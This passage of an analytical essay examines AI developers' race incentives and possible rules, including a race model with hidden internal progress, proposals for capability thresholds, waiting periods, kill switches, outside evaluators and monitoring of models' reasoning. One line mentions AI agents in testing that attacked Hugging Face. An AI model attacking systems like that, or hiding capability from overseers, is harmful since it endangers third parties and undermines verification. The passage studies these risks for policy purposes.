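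The effect of competition is clearer in the changes that the developers have all made. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system that governments have not yet replaced. The four companies had also dropped their bans on military use. They still had some choice in this area, since Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model.

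Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. He tells new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top" and considers it strong, though he accepts that there is also commercial pressure in the other direction. This is plausible because a developer notices immediately when it loses a good engineer to a rival.

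But companies can copy a retreat as easily as an improvement. One of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by withdrawing its promise to pause. The other developers had already begun to attach conditions to their promises, so Anthropic was not solely responsible. Recruits can also reward only what they can see from outside. A published policy or a refused contract may attract them, but until July 2026 an engineer choosing between job offers could not tell which company checked that its test environments were sealed.

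## Would rules that bind every developer change the incentives?

When a developer delays a model alone, most of the cost may come from losing its place to a rival. In the earlier example of a six-week delay at Anthropic, the wait itself cost $0.8 billion, but falling to second place raised the total to $6.4 billion. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer, would make the rivals wait too and remove most of the extra cost. Anthropic would then accept the delay if it lowered the chance of a serious failure by at least 1.6 percentage points, instead of almost 13.

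A company can refuse to adopt a limit on its own and still sincerely ask the government to impose the same limit on every developer. An opinion piece in Financial Express compares this with the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew that an unlimited arms race was dangerous, but neither could count on the other's restraint until they had found ways to limit both sides.

A common rule would not fully close the gap between private and social returns. In the same example, the delay is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of failure by at least about 0.6 points. If the actual reduction were between 0.6 and 1.6 points, developers would have a financial reason to oppose even a common rule, because much of the benefit would go to outsiders.

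### A race with a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without any rule. In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and can see what the other is doing. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

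A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 60 per cent a year, β is 40 per cent, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 20 per cent a year. If both keep to the threshold, it grows by 10 per cent, with no danger. Racing together is therefore better for them only if the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is below

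(1 − g)(α − β) = 10 per cent

A leader that slows down while its rival races gets a worse bargain. Its own progress adds 30 points less to its profit each year, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It will slow down alone only if the hazard is above

(1 − g)α = 30 per cent

Between these two rates, each firm would gain if both slowed down but would lose by slowing down alone. The formulas are exact when the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount.

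| Hazard above the threshold, per year | What the firms do when they can see each other's progress | Longest time that progress can stay hidden before pacing breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | Pacing is impossible |
| 12% | Race or pace | About 8 months |
| 20% | Race or pace | About 3.6 years |
| 40% | Pace | No limit |

In the middle two rows, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At the 20 per cent hazard, if firms discount future profits at 25 per cent a year, pacing together is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm, while racing together is worth 4.0. If one firm kept to the threshold while its rival raced, it would get only 1.8 years of profit and the rival would get 20, so the temptation to cheat is large.

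Firms can keep pacing despite this temptation because, in the pacing outcome, a firm that falls behind runs at full speed until it catches up. A firm that cheats therefore gains no lead and ends up with 4.0 from racing instead of 6.7.

The effect of a law would depend on the level of hazard in the table. At 40 per cent, self-interest could be enough to make the firms slow down without one. At 12 or 20 per cent, a rule would cost the firms nothing overall and would mainly assure each of them that the other will slow down. At 5 per cent, racing is worth ten years of profit and pacing 6.7, so the rule would cost each firm a third of its value and both would resist it. Yet a 5 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe could be intolerable to everyone else. The firms in this model count only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they counted any of society's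 losses.

Timing also matters, because firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. In the example with a 20 per cent hazard, they are willing to pause for about two years, but prefer to race if safety would take longer to catch up. If a government waits for clearer evidence of danger, developers may therefore be less willing to cooperate, even though the danger has grown.

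Faster safety research helps in this model because developers give up less by keeping to the safe pace. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, pacing would be the only outcome at a hazard of 20 per cent. The results of Gan's simulation were less encouraging, because racing labs used additional safety research as a reason to go faster.

#### Hidden models

Developers often use models internally long before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that secretly speeds up during an eight-month lag gains four months of full-speed progress on a rival that keeps to the threshold. The rival can then match the firm's speed but cannot close the gap.

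A longer lag makes cheating more profitable, which is why pacing breaks down after eight months in the second row of the table. Any lag also makes racing a possible outcome at high hazards. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

This version of the model assumes that a system creates danger only after deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so hidden progress is probably more dangerous than the model implies. The model also includes only two competitors, ignores uncertainty about where the threshold lies, and omits the cost of safety research, which it assumes advances by itself. It can explain why firms move too fast, but not why they might spend too little on safety at a given speed.

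### What people inside the companies have proposed

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to limit the pace of AI development, but did not ask for a particular limit.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes three steps that Amodei proposed in his September essay. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked growth in capability. Finally, governments would seek agreements with other countries, above all China, that took account of the risk of secret cheating. Amodei preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain capability, its developer would need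 evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

His November essay turned this into principles for legislation. As Mathur describes them, the law would:

- require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally;
- require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release;
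- give independent evaluators much the same access as employees;
- make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve its successors;
- forbid training or deployment beyond set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The last principle resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would bind every developer and a regulator could enforce it. That fits Anthropic's explanation that it withdrew the promise because of its rivals. The essay fits less well with Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which, as Calvin reads it, would override state laws and make models hard to block. Amodei now writes that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further.

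Reactions to Amodei's call for regulation were mixed, though *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted stricter measures, including Representative Greg Casar, who said slowing down was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

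#### Pachocki's shared limits

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can monitor and understand their models better. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, backed him. Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

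The score he uses is the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A score of 0.99 means this probability is typically e^(−0.99), or 37 per cent. The table combines that calculation with the figures in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

| Score on OpenAI's main test data | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities that appeared |
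|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason productively in written steps |
| About 0.76 | 47% | After an upgrade, a model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. This unpredictability is the main argument for such a measure. A developer can calculate the score during training, before anyone knows which dangerous abilities to test for. A limit based on the score could therefore take effect earlier than one based on a test for a specific ability, such as hacking.

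The measure also has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Reasoning in written steps makes a model much more capable without improving its score. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous system, so Pachocki would add other measurements.

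Pachocki's proposal leaves more of the trigger undefined than of the measure. He set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. His example of a milestone is a successor to the programs that monitor a model's written reasoning, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify how to measure success or who would verify it. Still, OpenAI published its own scores, although they show competitors where it stands. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, publishing such scores regularly would shorten the time a developer can hide its progress.

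### What developers must already do

The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed and has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each of the six companies that signed it with Trump. Amodei welcomed it but argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single company that breaks them can endanger the public.

European law is stricter. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for 2026 is likely to exceed $50 billion, so a fine the following year could exceed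 $1.5 billion. A fine of that size is more than the $0.8 billion cost of the six-week delay in the example, but much less than the $6.4 billion cost of losing first place.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

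Fines of that size would not outweigh the gain from an early release, and neither state law limits how quickly a developer can release a model. The laws work mainly by making developers disclose information that customers, journalists and courts can use.

#### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would go further. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. Emergency powers like these could stop a visible disaster, but they would do little about a race in which each step looks safe enough on its own.

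Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives them at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules.

Wiblin thinks that narrower measures have a better chance, including a law that would make companies secure their model weights before they train more powerful models. The law would apply to every developer. Developers might accept it because they already want to protect their weights from rivals, and each would know that the others had to pay for the same protection.

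### Which part of the gap each instrument closes

Some policy instruments make a developer bear more of the harm it causes, while others reduce what it can gain by getting ahead. An industry needs both kinds if its developers bear too little of the harm they cause and also gain too much from getting ahead. In Gan's simulation, removing only one of these problems left the risk of catastrophe well above its level under a common rule.

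| Instrument | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer pays for more of the harm to others | Harm that victims cannot trace, or that exceeds the developer's wealth; the race to be first |
| Insurance | Premiums charge for risk before an accident, if insurers can judge it | Losses above the available cover |
| Audits | Customers, courts and rivals learn about care they cannot see | A developer's wish to proceed despite a bad result |
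| Disclosure | Others share in safety knowledge; rivals cannot hide progress as long | The cost of the harm itself; companies may also report less than they know |
| Waiting periods | A new model speeds up research less quickly, for every developer | Accidents during training and testing; harm from existing models |
| Thresholds | No developer can pass the others while they improve safety | Dangers below the limit or outside the measure |

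The form of liability makes a large difference. According to the passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wants developers to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every safety law. Suppose that in the first section's example, a court defines reasonable care as spending $6.4 billion, the best level for society, and a developer that spends this much owes nothing. If we ignore its other losses, the developer will meet the standard as long as it expects that falling short would make it pay at least $184 billion, or 37 per cent, of the $500 billion in harm. If it had to pay regardless of how much care it took, it would spend $6.4 billion only if it expected to pay for all of the harm.

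A fault rule can therefore work even if victims identify the developer only half the time. But the court must know what reasonable care costs and achieves, which nobody can yet say for frontier AI. Audits and legal safety standards would help define reasonable care. The rule also fails for the largest disasters. For example, 37 per cent of $5 trillion in harm is $1.8 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth in November. Choi and colleagues found that even perfect liability would leave each firm a reason to get ahead of the other.

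Insurance would add little at present because so little cover is available. A law that required each developer to carry $300 million of cover, about as much as OpenAI had obtained, would insure less than a thousandth of the harm in the $500 billion example. The requirement could still be useful if insurers insisted on inspecting how developers contain their agents.

The value of an audit depends on who can act on the result. Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Its example is the separate compliance document that Anthropic wrote for SB 53. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this problem by letting regulators block a model. If a bad audit can stop a release, a developer has more reason to fix problems beforehand, but also more reason to hide them.

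#### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod" for the process in which AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the model, a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

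In his September essay, Amodei wrote of gaining a year or two. The 60-day wait produces 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, and at that rate a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. It would probably require a longer one, because the return seems to fall as the wait gets longer (the 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting). These figures come from a single model, and nobody can forecast the future it describes well.

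A waiting period is also meant to give people time to examine a model before it influences its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Two months may be long enough for a careful test but is unlikely to be long enough to solve an alignment problem that the test reveals, so a waiting period needs to be backed by a threshold or a power to block the model.

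### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Companies that ask for regulation may hope to burden their competitors with it. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, warns against letting developers form a "safety cartel". He thinks many of the developers' safety concerns are genuine, but also that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that in September the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones.

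Rules with a large fixed cost burden small companies more than large ones. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be about 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by exempting small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the Frontier Act's audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources. But an exemption leaves a gap if a small company builds a dangerous model.

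A limit on capability, by contrast, stops the leader first and lets everyone below the limit catch up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing outcome. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would do better to ask for expensive paperwork. The developers' support for shared limits is therefore some evidence against the charge that they only want to protect their leads, although a limit might also suit a leader that expected to be overtaken anyway.

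Shutdown rules are more troubling for competition. Since nobody can recall published weights, a strict requirement that developers be able to switch a model off could amount to a ban on powerful open-weight models. The danger might justify such a ban, but it would also remove the cheapest alternative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Von Thun proposes keeping safety rules but taking the decisions away from the companies, and using competition rules to prevent them from locking customers in.

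### Agreements between rivals

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A promise by several developers to delay their best models could look like such an agreement, and it would harm customers in some of the same ways. Companies that could agree on delays might also postpone a safe product and keep selling the old one. Amodei suggested in September that governments might have to arrange the discussions between developers and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

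A narrow antitrust exemption could let developers agree on tests, incident reports and limits on dangerous capabilities, but not on prices, customers or the release of models that had passed the tests. An outside evaluator could collect the confidential information and tell each developer whether its rivals had kept to the limits, without revealing their commercial plans.

Legislation largely avoids the antitrust problem, since developers that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Pacing does not always require an agreement either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm watches the other and responds in its own interest, and American law does not normally treat this kind of parallel conduct as illegal by itself. But in the same model, two firms that watch each other may also keep racing, and an explicit agreement or a law is the most obvious way to change what each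 firm expects the other to do.

### Developers abroad

An American rule would not bind a Chinese developer. Trump has argued for lighter regulation on the grounds that China might catch up. If foreign developers were less careful than American ones, a rule that slowed only American companies could make a catastrophe more likely.

Amodei replies that the American lead of six to twelve months leaves room for caution. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day waiting period would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. If the lead is only about four months, as Mozilla estimates, the waiting period would use up all of it. The comparison is rough because the delay builds up over several generations of models, and foreign developers may also slow down if they depend on copying American advances.

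He also wants to preserve the lead by other means, including blocking exports of AI chips and the equipment to make them, ending remote access to data centres from China, and protecting model weights. Better security is especially important because a foreign developer that can steal the leading model gains from every American advance, regardless of export rules. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights.

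Trade restrictions may hold China back without giving its developers a reason to slow down, but a shared danger could give them one. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, each side could gain by pacing its development if it saw the hazard as high enough and could observe the other's progress. Some Chinese companies take the danger seriously. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of increasingly capable AI.

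Verification would be much harder in China than in the United States, because METR cannot simply work inside a Chinese laboratory. In the example with a 12 per cent hazard, pacing fails once either side can hide its progress for more than eight months. Until inspectors or technical methods can reduce how long progress can be hidden, an American rule can safely slow development only by about as much as the American lead allows.
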